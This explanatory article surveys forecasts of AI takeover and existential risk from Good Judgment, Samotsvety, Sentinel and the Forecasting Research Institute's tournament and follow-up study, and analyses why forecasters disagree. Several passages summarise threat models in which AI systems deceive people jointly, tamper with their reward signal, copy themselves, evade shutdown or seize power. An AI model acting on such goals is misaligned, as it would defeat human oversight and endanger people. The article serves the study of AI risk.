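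The earlier reviewers' median total was roughly ten times that of the superforecasters. As with Carlsmith's own estimates, the gap begins at High-Impact Failures and widens at Disempowerment. But the reviewers disagreed widely with one another. The philosopher David Thorstad put the total at 0.00002%, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, put it above 77%. The reviewers also weren't a random sample of AI experts, so their median is weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe.

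Forecasters with strong records did not all give low estimates. Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's founders and one of the earlier reviewers, gave 30%. Five of the 21 superforecasters gave totals of 5% or more, and three of those five were AI experts.

### Where the argument lost people

Forecasters with similar totals often doubted different premises. One AI expert was certain about Incentives and Alignment Difficulty but gave High-Impact Failures a probability of 0.001%. Another put Disempowerment at 50% and Catastrophe at 95%, but gave Timelines 9% and High-Impact Failures 2%. One of the other superforecasters was certain that high-impact failures would occur if the earlier premises held, but still thought humanity had an 80% chance of keeping control.

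Earlier reviewers had given the main reasons for stopping at these points. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who put the total at 0.5%, thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily unless AI abilities jumped suddenly or many systems kept up a shared deception for a long time. He expected power to be spread among many actors, who would have computer security, control over computing hardware and help from other AI systems. An anonymous reviewer expected early accidents ("warning shots") to lead to fixes before anything worse happened. Thorstad doubted that a loss of human power would be permanent, and put Disempowerment at 0.5%.

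Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who put the probability of Disempowerment at 95%, expected almost the opposite. He thought useful warning shots might never come, and that governments and companies would probably respond badly if they did. Soares added that only AI systems within a narrow range of ability can do enormous damage and still be stopped by people.

The right probability for Disempowerment depends heavily on how wide that range is. If it's wide, people can learn from a trillion-dollar disaster, and the panel's 5% is reasonable. If it's narrow, a system able to cause such a disaster can probably also prevent people from shutting it down, and 5% is much too low. Experience forecasting elections and wars gives forecasters some sense of how institutions react to disasters, but it helps less in judging how quickly an AI system would go from dangerous to unstoppable.

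The question about catastrophe differs from the others because it requires a value judgment about a world that AI systems already control. Of the 20 superforecasters who gave a number alone, nine said 95% or more and seven said 20% or less. A median is a poor summary of such a divided group, and it can change a lot when a few people switch sides or join, which may be why it fell so far by May.

Two reviewers gave serious reasons for a low answer. Aschenbrenner suggested that the systems' values would probably be only slightly wrong, and might be better than human ones. Christian Tarsney thought it plausible that people ought to have given the systems power anyway. Some forecasters may instead have answered low because they misread the question. A forecaster who answers 0.1% may mean that the whole chain of events is very unlikely, rather than that permanent disempowerment would almost certainly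 be acceptable.

### The extra forecasts about AGI

Good Judgment also asked four questions outside Carlsmith's argument. Three of them closely match questions on which the Future Fund had published its own position in September 2022, although those numbers were Nick Beckstead's personal probabilities:

| Question | Panel, May 2023 | Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 12% | 20% |
| AGI by 2070 | 40% | none given |
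| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 60% |
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% (by 2200) | 15% |

Beckstead and colleagues had offered $500,000 for an analysis that lowered their estimate from 15% to 7%, a change they said would significantly alter the fund's thinking about AI. The panel's estimate of 6% was below that threshold, but the fund no longer existed by the time the estimate was final.

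The 6% is compatible with the panel's 1% for Carlsmith's argument. Multiplying 6% by the 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives about 2.4%, though the same caution about multiplying medians applies. This figure can be higher than 1% because it covers another 130 years and doesn't require all of Carlsmith's premises to be true.

The forecasts for 2070 of 40% for AGI and 80% for APS systems are harder to reconcile. An APS system only has to beat the best humans at some important tasks, whereas the Future Fund's definition of AGI required AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Carlsmith accepts that the different definitions make the two forecasts technically consistent, but questions whether they justify such a large gap.

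The forecast dates for AGI are also old. In 2026, a different panel of superforecasters, using another definition of AGI, gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it does, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith lowered his estimate of the risk a little. He had read some of the superforecasters' reviews, but their arguments had changed his mind only a little. He was unsure how much to defer to their numbers without persuasive arguments, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. He saw even less reason to defer on Catastrophe, which he regards as largely a matter of ethics.

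His first reason is weaker than it looks, as he partly acknowledges. Forecasters may differ more in how they weigh considerations than in which ones they list. If good forecasters are better because of how they weigh them, their written reviews could seem unimpressive even when their forecasts are right. A group's combined forecast may also reflect information that no single review contains.

Carlsmith did accept that the panel's result should affect his view. If high estimates would have made him more worried, low ones must make him less worried. How much less depends on how surprising they were, and he thinks he would have expected the panel's estimates to be lower than his, though he made no forecast beforehand.

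That expectation affects how much a low result should change someone's estimate. In a hypothetical example, someone puts the risk at 5%, is 80% confident that a panel will give a lower number, and would move to 9% if it didn't. The current estimate must equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. A low result should therefore bring the estimate down to 4%, because 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% = 5%. If the person had thought a low result only 50% likely, the same calculation would bring the estimate down to 1%.

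## Samotsvety's published estimates of AI timelines and takeover

Samotsvety's forecasters read the same Carlsmith report as Good Judgment's panel and were far more worried. When the group discussed it, almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave 10% or more. Eli Lifland, who had expected "tons of skepticism", mentioned this in a review of *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's book about the interests of future generations. A reader, Peter Wildeford, then asked for the group's numbers. The FTX Foundation, the charity behind the Future Fund, separately requested three forecasts about AGI. Lifland surveyed the group on five questions covering both requests, and Samotsvety published the results in September 2022.

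### The September 2022 poll

Eleven forecasters took part. The third column gives a separate aggregate for five of them, whose backgrounds come up below.

| Question | All 11 | Subgroup of 5 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
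| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

The first two questions, written in response to Wildeford, are conditional on no other catastrophe stopping AI development first. The FTX Foundation's three questions don't have this condition. "Misaligned takeover" means that AI systems with goals nobody intended take control, and "transformative AI" is roughly AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. The FTX Foundation also defined AGI by its effects, as AI that transforms the world as profoundly as cheap, complete substitutes for human labour would.

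The 38% is higher than the 25% partly because it is conditional on AGI arriving, and partly because it covers any existential catastrophe caused by AI, whether or not AI systems take over. The two figures are reasonably consistent. Nobody asked for the chance of AGI by 2070, but it should lie between the 32% for the next 20 years and the 73% for 2100. Multiplying those by 38% gives a range of 12% to 28%, which includes the 25%.

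The individual answers are much harder to reconcile. One member thought takeover very unlikely and another thought it close to certain, although both had strong forecasting records. The post gave no reasons, so readers can't tell whether the two disagreed about how hard alignment is, how well people would respond to accidents, or something else. Good Judgment's step-by-step survey does show where its forecasters disagreed.

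### Who the forecasters were

Samotsvety found some of its members through social connections, and Lifland acknowledges that this tilted the group toward effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. If members had picked up too high an estimate from their friends, averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove the error.

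Lifland tried to check this with the subgroup in the table, the five forecasters who hadn't been highly engaged effective altruists before they joined. Most had had little contact with the movement, and one shared its outlook without being involved. They gave lower estimates than the others for AGI within 20 years, takeover and catastrophe, but slightly higher estimates for AGI by 2100.

The gap between the two groups is probably wider than 14% against 25%, because the eleven forecasters include the five. If no extreme forecasts had been trimmed, the other six would have had to average about 38% on takeover, and about 53% on existential catastrophe given AGI, to produce the published figures.

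But five people's forecasts are weak evidence, since trimming the highest and lowest leaves only three. If those three were 7%, 14% and 27%, they would combine to 14%. If the forecaster who said 7% had said 27% instead, the aggregate would have been 22%, almost the same as the full group's.

A bigger sample wouldn't explain the gap either. Effective altruists might give high estimates because the people around them do, or because they have studied the arguments for longer. Some may have joined the movement because they were already worried about AI. Several of the five had also become more involved in the movement since joining Samotsvety, so they weren't quite outsiders.

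Effective altruism can't account for all of the difference from Good Judgment's panel. The subgroup's 23% is almost four times the 6% that the panel gave on a similar question about catastrophe given AGI. All eleven also chose to spend several weekly meetings on a report about AI risk, which is another kind of selection.

About five Samotsvety members had some expertise in AI, though Lifland's standard for expertise was fairly low. He gives his own background as an example. He did undergraduate research on making AI models resist deliberately misleading inputs, then worked at Ought on using AI for open-ended reasoning.

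### The January 2023 update

Epoch then asked for fresh numbers for a review of AGI forecasts. Samotsvety's members met on 21 January 2023, and eight submitted forecasts using the Turing-test definition described earlier:

| AGI by | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 31% | 20–40% |
| 2050 | 63% | 44–75% |
| 2100 | 81% | 67–93% |

Each forecaster also gave the year by which they thought AGI would be 50% likely. The average was 2041, the group's most quoted date. Six of the eight forecasters chose 2039 or earlier, while the other two chose 2050 and 2060, which pulled the average above the median of 2038.

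Two forecasters gave no year by which AGI would be 90% likely, because they thought a catastrophe might prevent it from ever arriving. The published average of 2164 excludes them, so it overstates the group's confidence that AGI will eventually arrive.

In September, Samotsvety had estimated a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. Just over four months later, its average date for a 50% chance was 2041. The group described its earlier figures as "a bit lower", which is fair for 2100 (73% in the earlier forecast, 81% in the later one) but understates the change for the next two decades.

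The forecasters gave three reasons. They had had more time to think, including about whether they were hearing a biased selection of arguments. They were also relying less on Laplace's law and similar rules, and more on thinking through likely progress year by year, along with the chances of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. They had also spent a lot of time using the latest AI systems and watched other people build products on them. Microsoft was then in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI.

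The second reason probably matters most. The group's average probability of AGI by 2030 was more than three times the figure from Laplace's law. Year-by-year reasoning uses far more information, but it depends on judgments about AI progress, and nobody had scored these forecasters on such judgments over long periods. For example, they thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, but called that adjustment highly uncertain.

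Some of the shift may come from the different definitions. An AI could pass a demanding Turing test years before it transforms the economy, so the January definition may describe an earlier event than the FTX Foundation's. A change in who took part is a less likely explanation, because much the same people had answered in September, though Samotsvety warned that members who find AI important might have been more eager to take part.

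### How others received the numbers

Epoch AI reviewed five forecasts based on judgment rather than an explicit model, and rated Samotsvety's the best. Eight staff members divided weight among the five according to how likely they thought each source was to be well calibrated on AGI. Samotsvety received 0.40 on average and Metaculus 0.23. Ajeya Cotra, who had built a well-known model of AI timelines, received 0.17 for her personal forecast, the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky 0.12, and a 2022 survey of AI researchers 0.08. Five of the eight put Samotsvety first, two put Cotra first, and one put Metaculus first.

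These weights measure reputation. Epoch explains that most of its staff already knew and trusted Samotsvety and Metaculus as forecasters, and it asks readers not to take the numbers too literally. Epoch and Samotsvety were also on friendly terms. Samotsvety called Epoch "our colleagues", and Misha Yagudin, one of Samotsvety's founders, commented on the review.

The review also shows that reasoning from current AI progress can produce much earlier dates. Cotra's model, which estimates how much computing power AGI would need, had a median of 2052, while three models based on broad historical patterns had medians after 2100. Epoch thought that Samotsvety's shift toward reasoning from current progress was a large factor in its earlier dates.

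Epoch's version of the forecast differs slightly from Samotsvety's own. It puts the chance of AGI at 28% by 2030, 60% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, with a median of 2043. Epoch fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers before combining them. This type of curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent someone who thinks AGI may never arrive. That is probably why Epoch's figure for 2100 is higher than the team's 81%.

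Lifland had published his own ranking of sources with the 2022 poll. First were individuals with excellent judgment who had spent a lot of time forecasting AI risk, and he named Cotra and Carlsmith. Samotsvety came second, a general superforecaster aggregate third, and AI experts with good judgment who hadn't spent much time on the subject fourth. He gave everything else little weight. He argued that Metaculus rewards quick forecasts on many questions, and guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done anything equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He thought most surveyed AI researchers hadn't considered the distant future carefully because it isn't their job.

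Lifland admitted he was biased about his own team. His ranking also relies on the assumption that long study of AI risk improves forecasts of it. The poll can't confirm this, and long study could equally lead people to adopt the field's shared mistakes.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, credits Samotsvety with an extremely good record and more knowledge of AI than other superforecasters, but says its members are also more "selected to think AI is a big deal". The article's summary table wrongly gives Samotsvety the same definition of AGI as Metaculus, whose four conditions include robotic skills. Samotsvety used a Turing test that doesn't require robotic skills, so the group's earlier date partly reflects an easier target.

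### The team's 2024 forecast and Sentinel

As of February 2026, the latest AGI timeline on Samotsvety's website was from January 2023, and its latest post was from October 2024. In that post, Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance that each of sixteen threats would kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. Six members gave forecasts for AI of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 10%, whereas a plain average would have given 17%. AI ranked below war (23%) and natural pandemics (22%) but well above climate change (2.5%) and biological weapons (2.2%).

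This time members published brief comments. One gave superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a 40% chance of arriving within the decade. This forecaster put the chance of a million AI-caused deaths in a year at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it did not. The overall chance was therefore 40% (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2), the highest of the six forecasts. Another member said their estimate varied between 0.2% and 20%.

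The 10% isn't an update to the 25% for takeover, because the two estimates cover different events. A war fought with AI weapons could kill a million people without AI taking control of anything, and at least one forecaster was unsure whether wars that AI causes should count.

Some members have published later AI forecasts through Sentinel, a team that looks for early signs of large-scale catastrophe. Sempere runs Sentinel, though he does most of his forecasting through Samotsvety. Sentinel uses language models to do a first sort of millions of news items a week, and its forecasters then estimate the probabilities of possible developments. Many of its AI questions resolve within about a year, the range at which forecasters have proven records.

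In late 2025 Sentinel gave a 34% chance (individual forecasts ran from 20% to 50%) that Nvidia would be allowed to sell its Blackwell AI chips directly to China before May 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic had a model called Claude Mythos that it considered too dangerous to release, partly because of its hacking ability. Sempere (2026) reported a 14% chance (5% to 25%) of a cyberattack or hacking campaign causing more than $15 billion in damage within a year. The forecasters believed that three email worms of the early 2000s had done that much damage, whereas forecasters of AI takeover have no comparable precedents.

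By mid-2026 Sentinel put the chance that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Claude Fable by March 2027 at 73% (65% to 80%). It defined a match as a score of at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. Sempere said Chinese models would reach that level if current trends continued, but that a chip shortage could stop them.

### Lifland's personal forecasts

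Lifland has continued to publish AGI dates, but with the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*. 80,000 Hours mentions that project's forecasts directly after Samotsvety's, and readers could easily mistake them for the team's current view. Lifland's history of changes appears in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026):

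| Date of forecast | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Starting point; he assumed people in AI safety leaned toward early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Faster progress than expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
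| April 2025 | 2031 | Results from the project's forecasting models |
| January 2026 | 2035 | Corrections to those models, then a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in AI coding than expected |

The 2021 figure was for transformative AI, while the recent ones are for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter standard than the Turing test Samotsvety used in 2023. Lifland's 2035 and the team's 2041 are therefore not directly comparable.

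Lifland's mid-2024 change is relevant to the worry about selection. He doesn't fully remember why he made it, but believes the people he was spending time with played a part. He may have learned from well-informed colleagues or drifted toward their opinions, and even a careful forecaster may find it hard to tell which.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again. It also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as technically possible, so they no longer allow for governments deliberately slowing it down.

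## The 2022 tournament and the debates that followed it

Good Judgment's panel and Samotsvety's forecasters reached very different estimates of AI risk but never had to argue with each other. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought superforecasters and experts together to debate for four months, and rewarded them for persuading one another as well as for accuracy. They still disagreed afterward, so in 2023 the institute picked 22 people with sharply opposed views on AI and had them debate for eight more weeks.

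### The tournament and its AI forecasts

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Hadshar reverses these numbers). Only some of the experts worked on AI, while others specialised in nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general.

Participants faced 59 questions. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams, and then exchanged arguments with other teams. The institute rewarded accuracy directly on short-range questions, used reciprocal scoring for those beyond 2030, and gave prizes for well-argued reasons. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' arguments.

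The main AI results below are group medians. The risk figures come from Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the report on the 2023 study, and the dates come from Hadshar. An AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI that kills more than 10% of people within five years. Extinction includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000. "Advanced AI" is a single system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in about 100 hours of play.

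| Question | Superforecasters | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 (32–34 people) | 2046 (9 people) |
| Philosopher Nick Bostrom says AGI exists, by 2030 | 1% (27–32 people) | 9% (5 people) |
| The same, by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| The same, by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |

The risk questions drew more answers than the questions about dates. At least 21 AI experts gave forecasts on extinction, but so few forecast the date of advanced AI that one or two different recruits could have moved the expert median by years. The typical range of dates was also wide, from 2035 to 2120 for superforecasters and from 2029 to 2100 for AI experts.

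The experts and superforecasters disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people, and much less about whether such a catastrophe would end in extinction. The experts' median forecast was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about 8 times for extinction. The experts' medians imply that about one AI catastrophe in four would end in extinction, and the superforecasters' imply about one in six. Dividing medians is only a rough guide, for the same reasons as multiplying them.

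Different expected dates for AGI only partly explain the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts about extinction risk. In a survey after the tournament, assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' extinction estimate from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' estimate was still six times as high.

The superforecasters considered AI an important threat despite their low numbers. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share.

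### What the teams argued

The teams' arguments over when AGI would arrive were mostly about whether developers could keep improving AI by making existing systems bigger. Forecasters who expected AGI late thought this would stop working and that new breakthroughs would be needed, and the timing of breakthroughs is very hard to predict. One team compared AGI to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem took about 10% of the work. Others expected developers to run short of training data, or pointed to earlier predictions of AGI that had failed.

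Forecasters who expected AGI sooner cited the latest language models and the number of milestones researchers had reached ahead of schedule. They also mentioned Gato, a Google DeepMind system that could do many different tasks, as a sign that AI could generalise. Forecasters on both sides cited war, since it might halt research or set off an arms race. One forecaster suggested that humanity might be living in a simulation whose operators wouldn't allow AGI.

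The most common argument for a low probability of extinction was that killing nearly everyone is extremely difficult. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand people live in uncontacted groups that don't depend on the rest of civilisation. Another argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons. Forecasters also expected armies to fight back, and governments to regulate AI and keep it away from nuclear weapons.

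The forecasters with higher estimates replied that an AI might design a pathogen, take over supply chains or invent weapons nobody has thought of. It might also kill people unintentionally, and one team imagined an AI removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Another argued that an AI which had learned to tamper with its own reward signal would have a strong reason to stop people from switching it off. People might also hand over control voluntarily, because armed forces want faster decisions and companies want profits.

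The argument that people in remote places would survive is a good reason to think extinction much less likely than catastrophe. It does little to explain the gap between estimates of catastrophe, because an AI could kill a tenth of humanity without reaching remote populations. Some forecasters said that killing even 10% would be logistically hard, but war and disease have come much closer to that figure than to killing everyone. The estimate for catastrophe depends more on whether AI systems would have the motive and the opportunity, and the teams had less evidence on that.

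### Why four months changed so little

Neither group persuaded the other much, but the superforecasters moved closer to one another. The spread (standard deviation) of their predicted dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' spread fell by 42% and the experts' tripled, although with only five experts, one person changing their mind could have caused that increase.

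Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of AI risk. That would favour the superforecasters' estimates if this skill carries over to long-range accuracy, but nobody knows whether it does. Superforecasters were no better than experts at predicting experts' forecasts, but they were better at predicting those of other superforecasters, perhaps because they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts.

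Several participants later said the debate had been poor. Damien Laird recalled that comments and chat messages dwindled as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, thought discussion had mostly finished after a couple of weeks, though the persuasion stages lasted almost three months. The organisers had asked everyone to work on at least 15 questions, but McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

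McCluskey also did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and found that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype. The main success McCluskey reported was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect, but softened after McCluskey recommended the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Another participant said that only about a third of their group joined in the discussion, and that one member believed humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Someone else saw people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050. But at least one participant thought the later stages had produced most of the best discussions, and a few absurd answers have little effect on a median. These accounts come from people who chose to comment, so they don't show how typical the problems were, but they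 make it harder to treat the XPT as a fair test of whether good arguments change minds.

The background material may have influenced the forecasts too. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% as the pessimists' position and hadn't wanted to go above it.

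### Eight weeks with 22 people

The 2023 study was partly a response to the obvious objection that the XPT's participants hadn't spent long enough on AI, or had never met anyone who could explain the case for worrying about it. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would bring their views closer.

The institute recruited 11 "sceptics" from the XPT, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and several had strong public forecasting records. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them, and the institute found others through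 a wider search.

Both sides forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. This definition was narrower than Carlsmith's or Samotsvety's. It excluded a world in which AI systems ruled over billions of living people.

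In April and May 2023, pairs from opposite sides held calls every two weeks to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be decisive, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

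| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |

The debate explained little of the small movement toward agreement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of them credited the public and political reaction to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. A fourth had moved some probability from extinction to AI takeover, which may be at least as alarming but didn't count under the study's definition. A fifth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and the sixth gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose, but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

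Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched what the other side had written for itself. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence. That seems right, since some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them, and someone can summarise an argument accurately without having thought hard about whether it's true.

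### Which near-term questions mattered

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. The organisers turned 33 into forecasting questions that took about ten minutes each, and gave four questions about an hour. For each question, everyone estimated how likely the event was and what their estimate of the risk would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's estimate would be if it didn't.

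The table gives some of the medians. For comparison, the starting estimates were 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
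| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The first question was the best at bringing the two sides together. It concerned METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or any similar group. It was the strongest point of potential agreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The report illustrates the calculation with two people it calls Blake and Yael:

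| | Risk now | Chance of the finding | Risk if found | Risk if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake start 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators find these abilities, the gap grows to about 30 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly changes. If evaluators don't find them, it shrinks to about 19. The geometric mean of the pair's odds gives the finding a 22% chance. Weighting the two outcomes by that estimate gives an expected gap of about 21.5 points in the study's calculation. So the most useful question in the study would remove only about 5% of their disagreement on average, mainly because Yael would become less worried if evaluators didn't find the abilities.

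The sceptics' expected changes were small partly because their starting estimates were low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Small expected changes therefore aren't in themselves a sign of stubbornness. Forecasters can also learn only so much about the rest of the century from events before 2030.

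For each side, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would lower its estimate by three quarters, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of new evidence, rather than simply planning to follow their friends. Either way, neither group considered the other's experts good judges of the evidence.

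Economic growth of 4% in the United States would not have changed the median person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe in either group, but the groups disagreed about the chance of much faster growth. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that AI had become dangerously capable, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

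All these conditional forecasts are fragile. The organisers asked twice how the risk would change if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said it would rise to 37%. After about an hour, the median answer was that it would fall to 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants mostly didn't expect new policies to change their views much, but political attention to AI was the most common reason they gave for lowering their forecasts during the study.

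### Agreement about the next thousand years

Despite their different headline numbers, the two sides agreed on a lot. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the sceptics didn't expect this to give AI control of the world any time soon. When asked in what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, with three sceptics saying never.

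In follow-up interviews and written comments, sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. A small share of important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software, and an AI would need robots to gain power over the physical world. Societies might also decide against using powerful AI, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

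A survey suggested by one participant asked about a longer list of bad outcomes. Besides extinction, the list included AI halving the world's population or reducing average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale, whether through misuse, accident or misaligned goals.

| At least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
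| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' three periods add up to about 40% rather than 30% because medians don't have to add up.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) took the main lesson of the research to be that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years. They do, but nobody has a record of forecasting the year 3000, and two people can both say 30% for different reasons. The row for this century is more informative. The sceptics gave AI a modest chance of doing serious harm this century, but almost no chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The concerned group's estimate is less than five times the sceptics' on this longer list, but more than 160 times theirs on existential catastrophe.

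The widest disagreement was over AI systems deliberately causing extinction by 2100, which the concerned group put at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%. Their estimates for people using AI to cause extinction were 0.5% and 0.03%, respectively. The sceptics accepted that an AI could have dangerous goals, but saw no reason to expect such goals rather than indifferent or friendly ones. They also argued that violence and deception have drawbacks for an AI, and that systems trained on human writing might pick up human values. The concerned group replied that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and that people might be in the way. They also thought that training could produce a system that behaved well in familiar situations and badly in new ones.

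Few of the sceptics thought the problem could be ignored. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Who has to prove what

These arguments stemmed from different initial assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions of upheaval usually fail. They reasoned that humanity would go extinct only if a long series of things went wrong, so they multiplied several modest probabilities and got a tiny one. A concerned participant pointed out that the same method makes survival look unlikely if survival requires a long series of things to go right.

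The method can't show which of these two starting points is correct. The concerned group justified theirs with a different precedent, which is that the arrival of humans has often been disastrous for less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would destroy humanity or that humanity would go on living safely alongside something smarter than itself.

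Readers took up the question of proof in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. One argued that the concerned group had to rely on long theoretical arguments because AGI has never existed and no technology has ever wiped out humanity. Sceptics can point to that record, the commenter said, while anyone predicting a break with it has to explain why. Another commenter, a superforecaster who had taken part in the XPT, replied that this doesn't make the long arguments any more reliable. This commenter said that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to convince careful people with good records, its supporters should trust it less.

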